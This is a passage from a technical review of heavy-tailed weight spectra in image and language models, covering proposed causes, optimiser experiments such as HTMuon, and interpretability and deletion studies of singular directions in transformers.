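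For language models, free energy had a correlation of −0.66 with LAMBADA accuracy in Pythia, and of −0.77 in Qwen3.5 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. Wilson and colleagues call this strong evidence, but with only six models a rank correlation has to reach 0.886 in magnitude to be significant at the 5 per cent level. If free energy were unrelated to accuracy, correlations at least this strong in either direction would occur about 18 per cent of the time for Pythia and 10 per cent for Qwen3.5.

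As with the exponents, parameter count might rank the models in each family better than free energy does. The group also acknowledges that the formula for language models does not strictly allow comparisons between models of different widths. But the matrix's shape is unlikely to explain the trend, because free energy would rise slightly with width for a random final matrix, whereas it tends to be lower in the more accurate of these models.

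### Whether heavier is really better

Wilson and colleagues say that raising κ makes the tail heavier, but *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* says that lowering κ does, and that κ falls as a network acquires structure. The two papers, which share three authors, disagree because they hold different things fixed.

If β is fixed, raising κ moves the whole eigenvalue distribution upwards, so the mean rises and large eigenvalues become more common. But the theorem that links a higher κ to a lower free energy covers the case where τ is close to zero and h is kept at its best value. The mean eigenvalue is then fixed at 1/λ, so β has to rise in proportion to κ and the exponential cuts off the tail sooner.

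The formulas for the mean and the mean square give the effect on the width of the spectrum. The variance divided by the squared mean is

γ + 2γ/κ,

which falls as κ rises. The table shows the effect for a matrix four times as long as it is wide, such as a 3072×768 matrix, with the mean eigenvalue fixed at 1.

| κ | β | Variance ÷ squared mean | Arithmetic ÷ geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
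| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.375 | 1.23 |
| Infinite (Marchenko-Pastur law) | Infinite | 0.25 | 1.15 |

At a fixed mean, a higher κ gives a narrower spectrum with a lighter tail, and free energy is lowest in the limit where the spectrum looks random. Wilson and colleagues derive this limit but argue that trained networks cannot reach it, because random weights would not fit the training data. On their account, among networks that fit the data, the best is the one whose spectrum stays closest to the Marchenko-Pastur law. Despite the paper's title, this is nearly the opposite of saying that heavier tails are better.

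The calculation is less conclusive for Pythia because its smallest eigenvalue isn't zero. The spectrum still narrows as κ rises if τ stays fixed, but it can widen if τ falls at the same time. The free energy is a better check. When λ is reset at every checkpoint, the free energy depends only on the ratio of the eigenvalues' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean, and it still follows Pythia's test error. So the eigenvalues of Pythia's final matrix generally become more even as the model improves.

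The Pythia result does not contradict the comparison of GPT and GPT-2 small, where the better model had heavier tails. That comparison averaged exponents over all layers of two separately trained models, while the Pythia result concerns one matrix during training. But the Pythia result cannot explain the GPT one, because a theory in which evenness improves quality does not explain why a better model would have heavier tails.

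### A rising κ and an early-settling spectrum

Pythia's κ keeps rising during training, while the spectra of GPT-2 and Llama-type models seem to settle early. These results may differ because they come from different matrices. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues measured the attention and feed-forward layers, whereas Wilson and colleagues drew their main conclusion from the final matrix. Yunis and colleagues found that the effective rank of a transformer's attention and feed-forward matrices falls during training, so the spectra of those matrices become less even, while the spectrum of Pythia's final matrix becomes more even.

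The results could also be compatible within a single matrix, because cosine similarity is not very sensitive to changes in the width of a spectrum. In the table above, raising κ from 1 to 4 halves the relative variance of the eigenvalues. If gamma distributions approximate the two spectra, the cosine similarity between their lists of singular values would still be about 0.99, and on a plot of cosine similarity the spectrum would appear to have already settled. Even in an untrained 3072×768 matrix, the singular values have a cosine similarity of 0.97 with a list of equal values.

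Pythia's training checkpoints are public, so researchers could compute κ, effective rank and cosine similarity for every matrix at the same training steps. If κ rises only in the final matrix, the difference from ResNet50 may come from choosing among tens of thousands of tokens rather than from how language models learn in general.

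## What could cause the tails and the differences

Pythia and ResNet50 differ in architecture, data, optimiser and number of passes through the data, so any of these could explain why their spectra develop differently. Knowing what produces a heavy tail would help in judging between these explanations. Researchers have proposed several causes of heavy tails, and more than one may operate in the same network.

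### Heavy-tailed entries

The simplest explanation proposed is that training gives a layer some very large weights. Martin and Mahoney model such a layer as a random matrix whose entries follow a power law. They compared the last layer of AlexNet with a random matrix of this kind with the same dimensions, and the two spectra look similar on a log-log plot.

Measured entries of trained matrices are mostly light-tailed, so large weights do not explain the heavy tails in the spectrum. The heavy-tailed random matrix is therefore best understood as a stand-in for correlations among the entries, which nobody knows how to model directly.

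### Noise that multiplies the weights

Stochastic gradient descent computes each update from a small random batch of examples, so every update contains some noise. Part of this noise multiplies the weights. Consider a network with a single weight w, an input x and a target y. One step with learning rate η gives

w′ = (1 − ηx²)w + ηxy.

The factor in front of w changes with each example. Even if it usually shrinks w, a run of large factors can carry w far from zero. Harry Kesten proved in 1973 that such a process leads to a power law in the long run. If the factor has size 2 one time in five and size ½ otherwise, the chance that w lies beyond a given distance from zero falls only by a factor of four each time that distance doubles. A larger learning rate or a smaller batch makes the factor more variable and the tail heavier.

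This agrees with the finding that small batches produce heavier-tailed spectra. But Kesten's process gives heavy tails to the weights themselves, while researchers measure the spectrum. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) derives heavy tails for the weights and leaves the spectrum to future work. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* adds that the effect, as studied so far, seems to occur mainly when training is chaotic.

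A version of the process that acted on singular values instead of single weights could avoid this problem. *From SGD to Spectra* (2025) takes this approach and gives equations for how noisy updates move the singular values. The resulting densities are gamma-type, and the paper describes them as having power-law tails. However, an ordinary gamma density decays exponentially in its tail, so it can resemble a power law only over a limited range.

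Researchers also disagree about whether the gradient noise is heavy-tailed. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) found heavy-tailed noise that grew in proportion to the gradient while training nanoGPT, a small language model, on web text. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) used four methods and found noise with lighter tails than any power law in every case it tested.

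Some of this disagreement comes from definitions. *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* found a power law when it compared the gradients of different parameters, but often something close to a normal distribution when it compared batches. This difference cannot explain the nanoGPT result, which also came from comparing batches. The dispute matters less than it seems, because Kesten's mechanism does not need heavy-tailed noise (the factor in the example above takes only two values).

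In Martin and Mahoney's batch-size experiment, the large-batch networks were undertrained. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* repeats the experiment with a small AlexNet and avoids this problem by continuing every run until the training loss is below 0.01. According to the slides for the paper, batches of 250 or more gave a Marchenko-Pastur bulk, with or without outliers. With batches of 100, 50 and 5, the fitted κ was 5.5, 1.9 and 0.001, where a lower κ means a heavier tail. In both experiments, smaller batches also meant more updates per pass through the data, so the noise from small batches may not be the cause.

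### A power law in the data

The tail could also come from the data. In both images and text, a few directions account for much of the variance, and the variance along the rest falls roughly as a power law. Each weight update is a sum of terms, each an error times an input, so a layer learns fastest along the directions where its inputs are largest.

A linear layer shows how this could shape the spectrum. Suppose the layer has to learn a target matrix whose singular values all equal 1, and weight decay of strength γ pulls its weights towards zero. Along an input direction with mean square λ, the layer ends up with the singular value

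λ / (λ + γ).

For three directions with λ = 1, 0.1 and 0.01, setting γ = 1 gives singular values of 0.5, 0.09 and 0.01, so the spread of the weights nearly matches that of the data. With γ = 0.001, the singular values are 0.999, 0.99 and 0.91, and hardly any of that spread is left. The same data can therefore produce a long tail or almost none, depending on how the layer is trained.

A stricter version of the idea is "power law in, power law out". *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* gives conditions under which a network's features inherit the exact tail exponent of the data. If this were the only cause, different architectures trained on the same data would have the same exponent. The paper rejects this because measured exponents differ between architectures, though some of those differences could come from aspect-ratio bias. The batch-size experiments are better evidence because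 the tail changes even when the data and architecture are fixed.

The data could still contribute. Liu, Paquette and Sous report in *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations* that the hidden activations of transformers, which are the inputs to the weight matrices, have power-law spectra with decay exponents below 1 that rise from layer to layer. If the exponents describe how eigenvalues fall with rank, a value below 1 corresponds to an α above 2.

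The spectrum also depends on what the network has to learn about the data. In Yunis and colleagues' experiment, random labels changed the effective rank even though the images were the same.

### A few large steps, without noise

Heavy tails can appear without gradient noise or a power law in the inputs. In *Crafting Heavy-Tails in Weight Matrix Spectrum without Gradient Noise*, Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer network with 1,000 inputs and 1,500 hidden units. The inputs were independent normal random numbers, and the target depended on only one direction in the input space. Every update used the whole training set, so there was no noise from sampling batches. They trained only the hidden layer's weights and fitted the output layer afterwards.

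One step of ordinary gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1 left the spectrum almost unchanged, while one step at 2,000 produced an outlier. One step of Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, also produced an outlier at a rate of only 0.1. Adam divides each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent size, so on the first step every weight moves up or down by the same amount.

These increases and decreases in the weights form a nearly rank-one pattern. If the pattern were exactly rank one and each weight moved by 0.1, its singular value would be about 122. The singular values of the random starting weights only reach about 70, so the pattern produces a clear outlier. The learning rate for gradient descent is very large mostly because the gradients in this network are so small.

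After ten large steps with either optimiser, the spectrum had a long tail. Kothapalli and colleagues attribute this to how successive updates interact with the weights. After one step, the top singular vector of the weights closely matches that of the update. After ten steps, the match is spread over many vectors, and the outlier has partly merged with the bulk.

This explanation is based on plots of the overlaps, and the researchers leave the exact link between the overlaps and the tail to later work. Accumulated signal does not always produce a tail; in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026), it produces a Marchenko-Pastur bulk with separate outliers.

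A tail formed in this way can contain learned information. *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) trained a network on a target with five relevant directions and found five large outliers plus a heavy-tailed bulk. In its heavy-tailed example, the space spanned by the top 100 eigenvectors aligned with the directions the network had to learn.

A heavier tail did not always mean a better network, though. With 2,000 training examples, Kothapalli and colleagues' network had an α of 1.8 and overfitted. With 8,000, the tail was slightly lighter, with an α of about 1.9, but the test loss was much lower. Adding noise to the labels also made the network worse, but the spectrum did not clearly show it. The published version, *From Spikes to Heavy Tails* (2025), limits its claim to the early phase of training and calls its setting much simpler than a large network.

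These experiments rule out gradient noise as a necessary cause, but it may still be the main cause in ordinary training, where steps are smaller and far more numerous. The final exponent is not enough to determine whether it is. *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (2026) points out that a network that first develops a heavy tail at step 5 and one that does so at step 190 can end with similar exponents.

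### Restrictions on the singular vectors

*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* offers an explanation based on entropy. It describes training as a compromise between lowering the loss and staying close to the random starting distribution. A "temperature" sets the balance and falls during training. In this account, training favours features that allow many different final layers to fit the data.

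In an unstructured random matrix, the eigenvectors can point in any direction. If the architecture restricts those directions, fewer pairs of eigenvalues repel each other, which lowers κ and lengthens the tail.

The paper estimates κ for several types of structure in a matrix that compares training examples with one another. With 1,000 examples and ten outputs, this matrix has 10,000 rows. The estimates are:

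| Structure of the matrix | κ |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 |
| Eigenvectors built by combining those of two smaller matrices | About 100 |
| Separate 10×10 blocks along the diagonal | About 9 |
| Diagonal | 0 |

The theory explains how a matrix with light-tailed entries can have a long-tailed spectrum, and it allows the data and the training procedure to affect the tail. But nobody has derived κ for a convolutional layer or an attention layer, so the theory does not predict how image and language models should differ. Researchers instead obtain κ by fitting the spectrum they want to explain. Architecture cannot be the only influence on κ, because κ changed greatly in the batch-size experiment while the architecture stayed the same.

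A better test would measure the restrictions on the singular vectors directly, then check whether they predict the tail. According to the paper, it is premature to link its parameters precisely to how well a model generalises.

### The special value α = 2

*SETOL*, by Charles Martin and Christopher Hinrichs, presents a theory of why a heavy-tailed layer should generalise well. It treats the trained network as a teacher, and a layer's quality depends on how well students with similar weights reproduce the teacher's output. The theory is "semi-empirical" because it takes the measured spectrum as an input.

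Martin and Hinrichs assume that the part of the layer that generalises lies in the tail, and that the tail eigenvalues multiply to 1. They use the second assumption to find where the tail begins. In an ideal layer, this starting point should match the cut-off λmin from the power-law fit, and they find that the two converge when α is near 2. They regard α below 2 as a sign of overfitting.

The product condition does not single out α = 2 by itself. For an exact power law, the average of ln λ in the tail is ln λmin + 1/(α − 1). The eigenvalues therefore multiply to 1 whenever

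λmin = e^(−1/(α − 1)),

which is 0.37 for α = 2 and 0.61 for α = 3. Doubling every weight also breaks the condition without changing α. The special role of α = 2 thus depends on how the weights are scaled and on what researchers observe in trained networks.

Many good language models also have average exponents well above 2, such as 3.81 for GPT-2 XL. Under the theory, many of their layers would be less than ideal, which is possible but hard to check independently. The theory also starts from a measured spectrum, so it cannot explain why training produced that spectrum.

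### Separating architecture from data

Most comparisons between image and language models change both the architecture and the data. Separating the two requires all four combinations:

| | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Many measured spectra, including AlexNet, VGG and ResNet | No published comparison seems to exist |
| Transformer | A few measurements of vision transformers | Many measured spectra, including BERT, GPT-2, Pythia and Llama |

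Vision transformers are the most useful case, because they share an architecture with language models and a type of data with convolutional networks.

The best available measurements are the tests by Mason-Williams and colleagues. The vision transformer falls between ResNet34 and GPT-2 in the share of layers where a log-normal fitted significantly better than a power law. If the layers are treated as independent, the gap between ResNet34 and GPT-2 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the vision transformer does not differ significantly from either. Fifty layers from one model are not enough to tell whether architecture or data causes the gap.

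The pruning results of Lu and colleagues and the free energies of Wilson and colleagues do not settle the question either, because neither shows whether the spectra of vision transformers look more like GPT-2's or ResNet34's.

### Word frequencies

If the data do matter, the most obvious difference is that words vary greatly in frequency, while the ten classes of CIFAR-10 are equally common. In English, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words that followed this rule exactly, the most common word would make up about 9 per cent of the text, the thousandth would appear once in 11,000 words, and the rarest once in 570,000.

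A language model updates its weights for rare words in occasional bursts. *Can Entry-Wise Clipping Give Spectral Control of Stochastic Gradients?* (2026) gives rare expressions as one reason gradient noise is heavy-tailed and does not average out within a batch. Word frequencies could also affect the spectrum through the covariance of the inputs. If each word is a separate input direction, the eigenvalues of the covariance are proportional to 1/rank, which corresponds to α = 2.

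Both effects should be strongest in the embedding matrix and the final matrix, where each word has its own row or column. This might help explain why Pythia's final matrix becomes more even during training while other transformer matrices become less even. This is only a conjecture, because there seem to be no experiments that change word frequencies and measure the spectra. Image data can also have a power law, as the inputs of CIFAR-10 do, so the frequencies of the outputs may matter more than the spectrum of the inputs.

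### Passes, optimisers and weight decay

Language models usually train on most of their text about once, while image classifiers may train on each picture hundreds of times. Repetition can change what a network learns. Kothapalli and colleagues note that in some theoretical settings, repeated passes of stochastic gradient descent find a target direction that a single pass misses. Repetition also allows a network to fit its training data almost perfectly, as ResNet50 did.

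The small translation models are a useful exception because they made many passes over their training text. Their exponents fell early and then mostly settled. Nobody has trained the same models for as many steps on fresh text, so the effect of repetition is still unknown.

The optimiser often differs too. Researchers often train convolutional image networks with stochastic gradient descent and momentum, and transformers with Adam or AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately. In Kothapalli and colleagues' network, ten steps of Adam with a learning rate of 1 gave a heavier tail than ten steps of gradient descent with a learning rate of 2,000.

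Yunis and colleagues found that effective rank fell with both types of optimiser. The optimiser may affect how heavy the tail becomes, but it does not seem to determine whether the large singular values separate from the rest. ResNets and vision transformers are also harder to compare because they often differ in optimiser as well as architecture.

Weight decay alone does not change the shape of a spectrum. But when the layer is also learning, weight decay suppresses directions with weak inputs, as in the linear example, and makes the spectrum less even. Comparisons between networks should match the total shrinkage rather than the nominal weight decay setting.

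### Changing the tail with the optimiser

Researchers can deliberately change the spectrum of the updates by using the Muon optimiser. Like many optimisers, Muon keeps a running average of past gradients, the momentum matrix M = USVᵀ. It replaces all the singular values in S with numbers close to 1, so the update is approximately UVᵀ. Strong and weak directions then receive steps of about the same size.

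Pang and colleagues argue that this makes the tails of the weight spectra too light. Their alternative, HTMuon, raises each singular value of M to a power p between 0 and 1, giving the update

USᵖVᵀ.

This is Muon when p is 0 and stochastic gradient descent with momentum when p is 1. The researchers mostly use p = 0.125, which turns singular values of 100, 10 and 1 into 1.78, 1.33 and 1. Strong directions still get larger steps than weak ones, but the differences are much smaller than in the momentum matrix.

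In the Llama-type models and ResNets that the group examined, HTMuon gave most layers a smaller α than Muon. It also performed better in every comparison below. (Llama and GPT-2 rows give perplexity, where lower is better. The others give accuracy in per cent.)

| Model and data | Standard optimiser | Muon | HTMuon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-type, 60M parameters | 31.85 (AdamW) | 28.80 | 27.88 |
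| Llama-type, 135M | 23.33 (AdamW) | 22.23 | 21.25 |
| Llama-type, 350M | 16.96 (AdamW) | 16.81 | 16.79 |
| Llama-type, 1B | 15.11 (AdamW) | 14.33 | 14.17 |
| GPT-2 small | 25.19 (AdamW) | 22.46 | 22.20 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 77.82 (SGD with momentum) | 77.95 | 78.24 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 78.57 (SGD with momentum) | 79.85 | 80.16 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.15 (SGD with momentum) | 95.39 | 95.63 |
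| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 95.16 (SGD with momentum) | 95.97 | 96.13 |
| ViT-Tiny, ImageNet | 67.67 (Adam) | 71.02 | 71.16 |

HTMuon clearly improves on Muon in the two smallest Llama-type models, where it lowers perplexity by 3 to 4 per cent. The improvement almost disappears at 350 million parameters and is about 1 per cent at 1 billion, where the group applied HTMuon only on every fifth step to save time. The image gains are at most 0.31 percentage points, and the tables don't show the spread between repeated runs, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. The paper reports only accuracy for the vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, so it is unclear whether HTMuon changed its tails.

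The gains in the small Llama-type models seem to come from HTMuon's modified update. In the 60-million-parameter model, perplexity was 28.80 with Muon alone, 28.64 when HTMuon was applied on every 25th step, 28.36 on every fifth step and 27.88 on every step.

Pang and colleagues also imposed a fixed tail by keeping the singular vectors of the momentum matrix and replacing the k-th largest singular value with k^(−0.25), which corresponds to α = 3. This version beat Muon but not HTMuon on the Llama-type models, and it again produced smaller exponents in the weights. This suggests that much of the benefit does not require the exact singular values of the momentum matrix.

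But it does not prove that heavier tails in the weights make a model better. With the fixed tail, the optimizer still takes the largest steps along the strongest directions and the smallest along the weakest, which probably contain more noise. Taking smaller steps along noisy directions could improve the model directly, with the heavier tail in its weights as a side effect. HTMuon's weights also had smaller norms than Muon's in the Llama-type models, so the tail was not the only property that changed.

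The results for other values of p are also hard to reconcile with a simple rule that heavier tails are better. The updates have their heaviest tails at p = 1, which corresponds to stochastic gradient descent with momentum, yet that method was less accurate than Muon on every ResNet in the table. The best value of p was much smaller, usually about 0.125. Muon also gave lower perplexity than AdamW in every language model, so heavier tails in AdamW's weights would be further evidence against the rule. However, the paper's plots compare Muon's exponents only with those of HTMuon, its fixed-tail version and COSMOS, a variant of Muon.

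A simple control would assign the same heavy-tailed step sizes to the singular directions at random, to separate the effect of the tail from the choice of directions. If this version also beat Muon, the tail would be a plausible cause of the improvement. If it did worse, the benefit would probably come from favouring strong directions.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Separating the effects of architecture and data on the difference between image and language models requires training a convolutional network and a transformer separately on images and on text, under the same conditions. One way is to encode image patches as symbols from a vocabulary as large as the text vocabulary. Both networks could then learn to predict the next symbol in either kind of data. Splitting a convolution with 768 channels by kernel position gives 768×768 matrices, the same shape as the transformer's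 attention weight matrices.

All four networks should use the same optimiser, batch size, number of steps and total weight decay, and each should be trained from several random starts. The researchers would measure both ends of every spectrum during training and compare the networks at the same step counts. The cause would be architecture if the spectra differed mainly between convolution and attention, or the data if they differed mainly between images and text.

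Further runs could then change one condition at a time:

| Change | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| Make symbol frequencies nearly equal by randomly replacing each common word with one of several interchangeable symbols | If word frequencies matter, the spectra of text models move towards those of image models, especially in the embedding and final matrices |
| Repeat a small data set instead of using fresh data, for the same number of steps | If repetition matters, text models develop more like ResNet50 |
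| Replace AdamW with stochastic gradient descent | If the optimiser matters, the tails change even when the two networks reach the same loss |
| Remove weight decay | If weight decay maintains the tail, directions with weak inputs catch up and the spectrum becomes more even |
| Use the whole data set for every update, with the same number and size of steps | If gradient noise matters, the tail becomes lighter |

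The last change would take a lot of compute for text, but a small data set would be enough. This change would also avoid the main weakness of the batch-size experiments.

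## What singular directions reveal about a model's computation

A spectrum could help locate where training has changed a network, as when Staats and colleagues matched outliers with the main directions of a layer's inputs. Singular values alone cannot identify what the network learned, however. If random rotations replace U and V in a trained matrix W = USVᵀ, every singular value stays the same, and so does the tail exponent α. But the new matrix responds to arbitrary input directions and produces arbitrary outputs, so whatever the layer had learned is gone.

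*Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* reports a similar experiment on real models. Permuting the singular vectors damaged several abilities, even though the singular values stayed the same. An exponent describes only the singular values, so it can at most suggest where in the weights to look. Finding out what those weights do requires examining the singular vectors.

### Reading a singular vector through the vocabulary

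Each attention and feed-forward layer of a transformer adds its output to the token's vector. After the last layer, GPT-2 scores each of about 50,000 vocabulary tokens as the possible next token by computing the dot product of this vector with a stored vector for that token. An analyst can do the same with a singular vector v by computing eₜ · v for every token t, where eₜ is the token's stored vector, and looking at the tokens with the highest scores.

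When a layer adds an output direction v, the tokens associated with v become more likely. The tokens associated with an input direction are those that the layer's input vector already makes more likely when the layer responds strongly.

Conjecture tried this on GPT-2 in 2022. For attention, it used the product of each head's value and attention-output matrices, which has at most 64 nonzero singular values. In head 10 of block 22 of GPT-2 Medium, the directions with the largest singular values gave these lists:

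| Singular vector | Highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|
| First | Very common words |
| Second | Writing and written things |
| Third and fourth | Recordings and ways of recording |
| Fifth and sixth | Journals, newspapers and reading |
| Seventh | Social media, especially Twitter |

Random matrices gave lists with no common theme. The lowest-scoring tokens can also have a theme, because reversing the signs of both u and v leaves the matrix unchanged. In another head of the same block, one end of a list had words about fire and the other end had words about ice.

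Conjecture also tested whether the lists predict what the model does. It deleted a direction associated with fire and gave the model a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire". The probability of "fire" fell much more than when Conjecture deleted other directions from the same head. Deleting a direction associated with ice raised the probability of "fire". These results are better evidence than a plausible list, but deleting one direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour.

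Conjecture labelled 960 directions in GPT-2 Medium's up-projections by hand, counting a direction as interpretable if roughly 70 to 80 per cent of its top tokens shared a theme. Most directions in the later blocks met this threshold, but few in the earliest blocks did. The hand labels were also less clear for directions with smaller singular values, whereas automatic labels from GPT-3 showed no such decline over the first 30 directions. Conjecture calls this a major inconsistency and notes that GPT-3 tended to find themes where there were none.

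A short list of tokens also leaves out much of the direction. When Conjecture converted the top tokens of a singular vector back into a vector, the result had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the original. The lists show what a layer could do, but not what it does with a particular sentence.

The method worked much less well on query and key matrices. Conjecture suggests that these matrices often match tokens by position or grammatical role, so their directions need not correspond to groups of related words. Yet query and key matrices have some of the largest outliers in language models, so vocabulary lists can be least informative for the matrices that show the clearest signs of learning.

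### Singular directions in image networks

The nearest counterpart for image networks is a study of convolutional layers that Brown describes. The researchers computed the singular vectors of a layer's weights and projected the layer's activations onto each one. They treated each projection as an artificial neuron, looked for images that activated it strongly, and generated others designed to do so.

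In VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the top direction tended to respond to a texture like fur or hair, which many classes share. Such a texture does little to identify any particular class, and in this way it resembles the common words in GPT-2's top directions. Brown also judged, qualitatively, that singular directions were sometimes easier to interpret than the network's neurons.

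Directions are harder to interpret in image models, which have no vocabulary. GPT-2's layers all add to the same token vector, so the final vocabulary scores give at least a rough interpretation of directions in earlier layers. VGG-16 passes each layer's output through a nonlinear function and then through new weights, so a direction in an early layer has no fixed relation to the final classes. The analyst has to infer its meaning from images, and the interpretation depends on which images are available.

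The final layer is an exception, because its output directions can be read as combinations of classes. Vision transformers would allow a closer comparison with GPT-2, since their layers also add to a shared vector that could be projected onto class names. But ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes would give a much coarser description than GPT-2's 50,000 tokens, and they include no class for properties such as "curved edge".

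### When several features share a direction

A singular vector may not correspond to a single feature (a property of the input that the model represents), even if the vector is readable. A network can represent more features than its vectors have dimensions if the feature directions are not perpendicular. Singular vectors are always perpendicular, and a matrix has at most as many of them as the length of its shorter side.

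For example, suppose a layer responds to two features along unit vectors f₁ and f₂, which are 60 degrees apart. It produces the perpendicular outputs g₁ and g₂, so

W = g₁f₁ᵀ + g₂f₂ᵀ.

The input singular vectors point along f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂, with singular values of 1.22 and 0.71. Neither vector is one of the features. If an analyst deletes the smaller singular value, the layer loses the difference between the features and produces the same output for both, 0.75(g₁ + g₂).

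With more features, the problem gets worse. If there are 100 features and each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.1, the largest singular value is 3.3 and its vector points along the average of the features. This might be why the top directions in GPT-2 and VGG-16 respond to such general properties. The other 99 singular values all equal 0.95. When singular values are equal, any rotation of their vectors gives an equally valid decomposition, so interpreting those vectors one by one would be meaningless.

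When two singular values are nearly equal, a small change to the matrix can turn their singular vectors by a large angle. In a symmetric 2×2 matrix with singular values 2 and 1, changing the off-diagonal entries by 0.01 turns the singular vectors by about 0.6 degrees. If the values are 1.01 and 1.00, the same change turns them by about 32 degrees.

The spectrum can help with interpretation by showing which singular vectors are likely to be stable. Large outlying singular values are usually far enough apart that a small change to the matrix barely alters their vectors. In the earlier example of a random 768×768 matrix, neighbouring singular values differ by only about 0.0014 on average, so a small change can alter individual vectors in the bulk a lot. It is safer to study those vectors in groups.

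Researchers often look for overlapping features with sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a much larger set. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) proposes reading the singular vectors of feed-forward matrices instead, which requires no extra training. *Beyond Components* (2025) applies a similar decomposition to attention heads and feed-forward layers and reports several independent computations within a single head. Singular vectors can thus split a component into smaller parts, but they cannot give each feature its own direction when there are more features than dimensions.

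### Deleting the largest directions

*Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* reports the most detailed deletion experiment. It tests three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, and the instruction-tuned Phi-3-Mini. The researchers chose 39 layers from the weights alone, before looking at any test results. A layer qualified if it had a low tail exponent and its largest singular values were unusually large compared with its smallest.

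They deleted the top 1 per cent of the singular directions from the query and key matrices of each attention head in these layers. For a head with 128 directions, this meant deleting two from each matrix. The top 1 per cent accounted for between 31 and 41 per cent of the sum of squared singular values, depending on the model.

The control changed each matrix by the same amount in random directions. For example, if deletion subtracts a matrix with singular values of 5 and 4, the control subtracts one with the same singular values but random singular vectors. The table shows average scores over five benchmarks covering school mathematics, science questions, reading comprehension and other reasoning tasks.

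| Model | Original | Top directions deleted | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.9 | 35.1 | 54.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.3 | 34.2 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66.2 | 38.8 | 62.7 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 54.2 | 32.0 | 51.6 |

Across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the edited models kept between 42.1 and 89.2 per cent of their original scores. Both extremes came from Phi-3-Mini. In every combination, deletion lowered scores more than the five random controls did on average, and 18 of the 20 differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

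Larger edits also did more damage. Halving the top singular values lowered Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 57.8 to 46.8 per cent, and deleting them lowered it to 32.7 per cent.

These results are good evidence that the damage depends on which directions are removed, since equally large changes in random directions did much less harm. But a simple account is hard to reconcile with another control, in which the researchers replaced Llama's top directions with random ones that had the same singular values. Average scores fell by only 7.0 points, compared with 22.8 when they deleted the top directions without replacing them.

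The paper treats this as evidence that the learned directions matter, because the 7.0-point loss is larger than the 3.1-point loss in the random control. But losing those directions does not explain all the damage from deletion, since random replacements remove exactly the same directions and still prevented more than two-thirds of it. The results also don't fit the idea that the heads mainly need large attention scores, whatever their source, because enlarging the remaining singular values to restore the matrix's overall size did not improve GSM8K accuracy.

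Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. What appears to be the same query-key edit in Llama lowers the MMLU score by 26.9 points in the main results but by 13.8 in a comparison of layer types. The contrast with random directions is too large for such discrepancies to explain, but they may account for smaller differences between parts of the model.

### Concentrated singular values and peaked attention

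The researchers propose that a few dominant singular values help a head attend to a small number of relevant tokens. For two token vectors x and y at a fixed distance apart in the text, the attention score is

z = Σ sₖ(x · uₖ)(y · vₖ),

where sₖ, uₖ and vₖ are the singular values and vectors of the query-key product. If many terms contribute about equally, their sum tends towards a normal distribution. If a few terms dominate, very large scores can be more common. Attention gives each token a weight proportional to the exponential of its score, so one unusually large score can take most of the weight.

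Kurtosis measures how common such extreme scores are and equals 3 for a normal distribution. In the simplest case, all the dot products are independent standard normal numbers, and the kurtosis of z is

3 + 6/r,

where r is the participation ratio of the squared singular values. With 64 equal singular values, r is 64 and the kurtosis is 3.09. With a single nonzero singular value, r is 1 and the kurtosis is 9.

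Real token vectors are not independent normal numbers, so the paper proves a lower bound under weaker conditions:

kurtosis ≥ 3 + (1 − η)c / (Λ²r).

In this formula, c measures how prone the terms are to extreme values, Λ limits their variance and η accounts for dependence between them. For a typical Llama layer, r is 6.2 and the bound is 3.17. The observed kurtosis was much higher, so the theorem correctly predicts the direction of the effect but accounts for little of its size.

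The theorem covers only query-key products, so it does not explain why deleting the top directions from the value and attention-output matrices, or from the feed-forward matrices, also damaged Llama. Its conditions held in 28 of the 39 layers. It also concerns the scores before they become attention weights, so it does not prove that the head attends to the right tokens.

The researchers therefore measured the later steps in 400 examples. After deletion, the kurtosis of the scores fell by 31 per cent and the share of attention on relevant tokens fell by 18 percentage points. The model attached a value to the wrong person or object in 33 per cent of answers, up from 12 per cent, while arithmetic errors rose only from 20 to 24 per cent. These results fit the proposed explanation, but a general disruption of attention could also cause such confusion, so the pattern is not specific to concentrated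 singular values.

The paper's exponent, a, differs from α. It takes the k-th largest singular value to be proportional to k^(−1/a), so a = 2(α − 1). The paper selects layers using a threshold of a = 2.5, which corresponds to α = 2.25 if the fit follows this definition.

### Deleting the smallest directions

Sharma, Ash and Misra found earlier, in *The Truth is in There* (2023), that deleting singular values can also improve a model's answers. Their method, LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), keeps the largest singular values of one weight matrix and deletes the rest, with no further training. They used a fifth of each data set to choose the matrix and the number of singular values to keep, then tested the result on the remainder.

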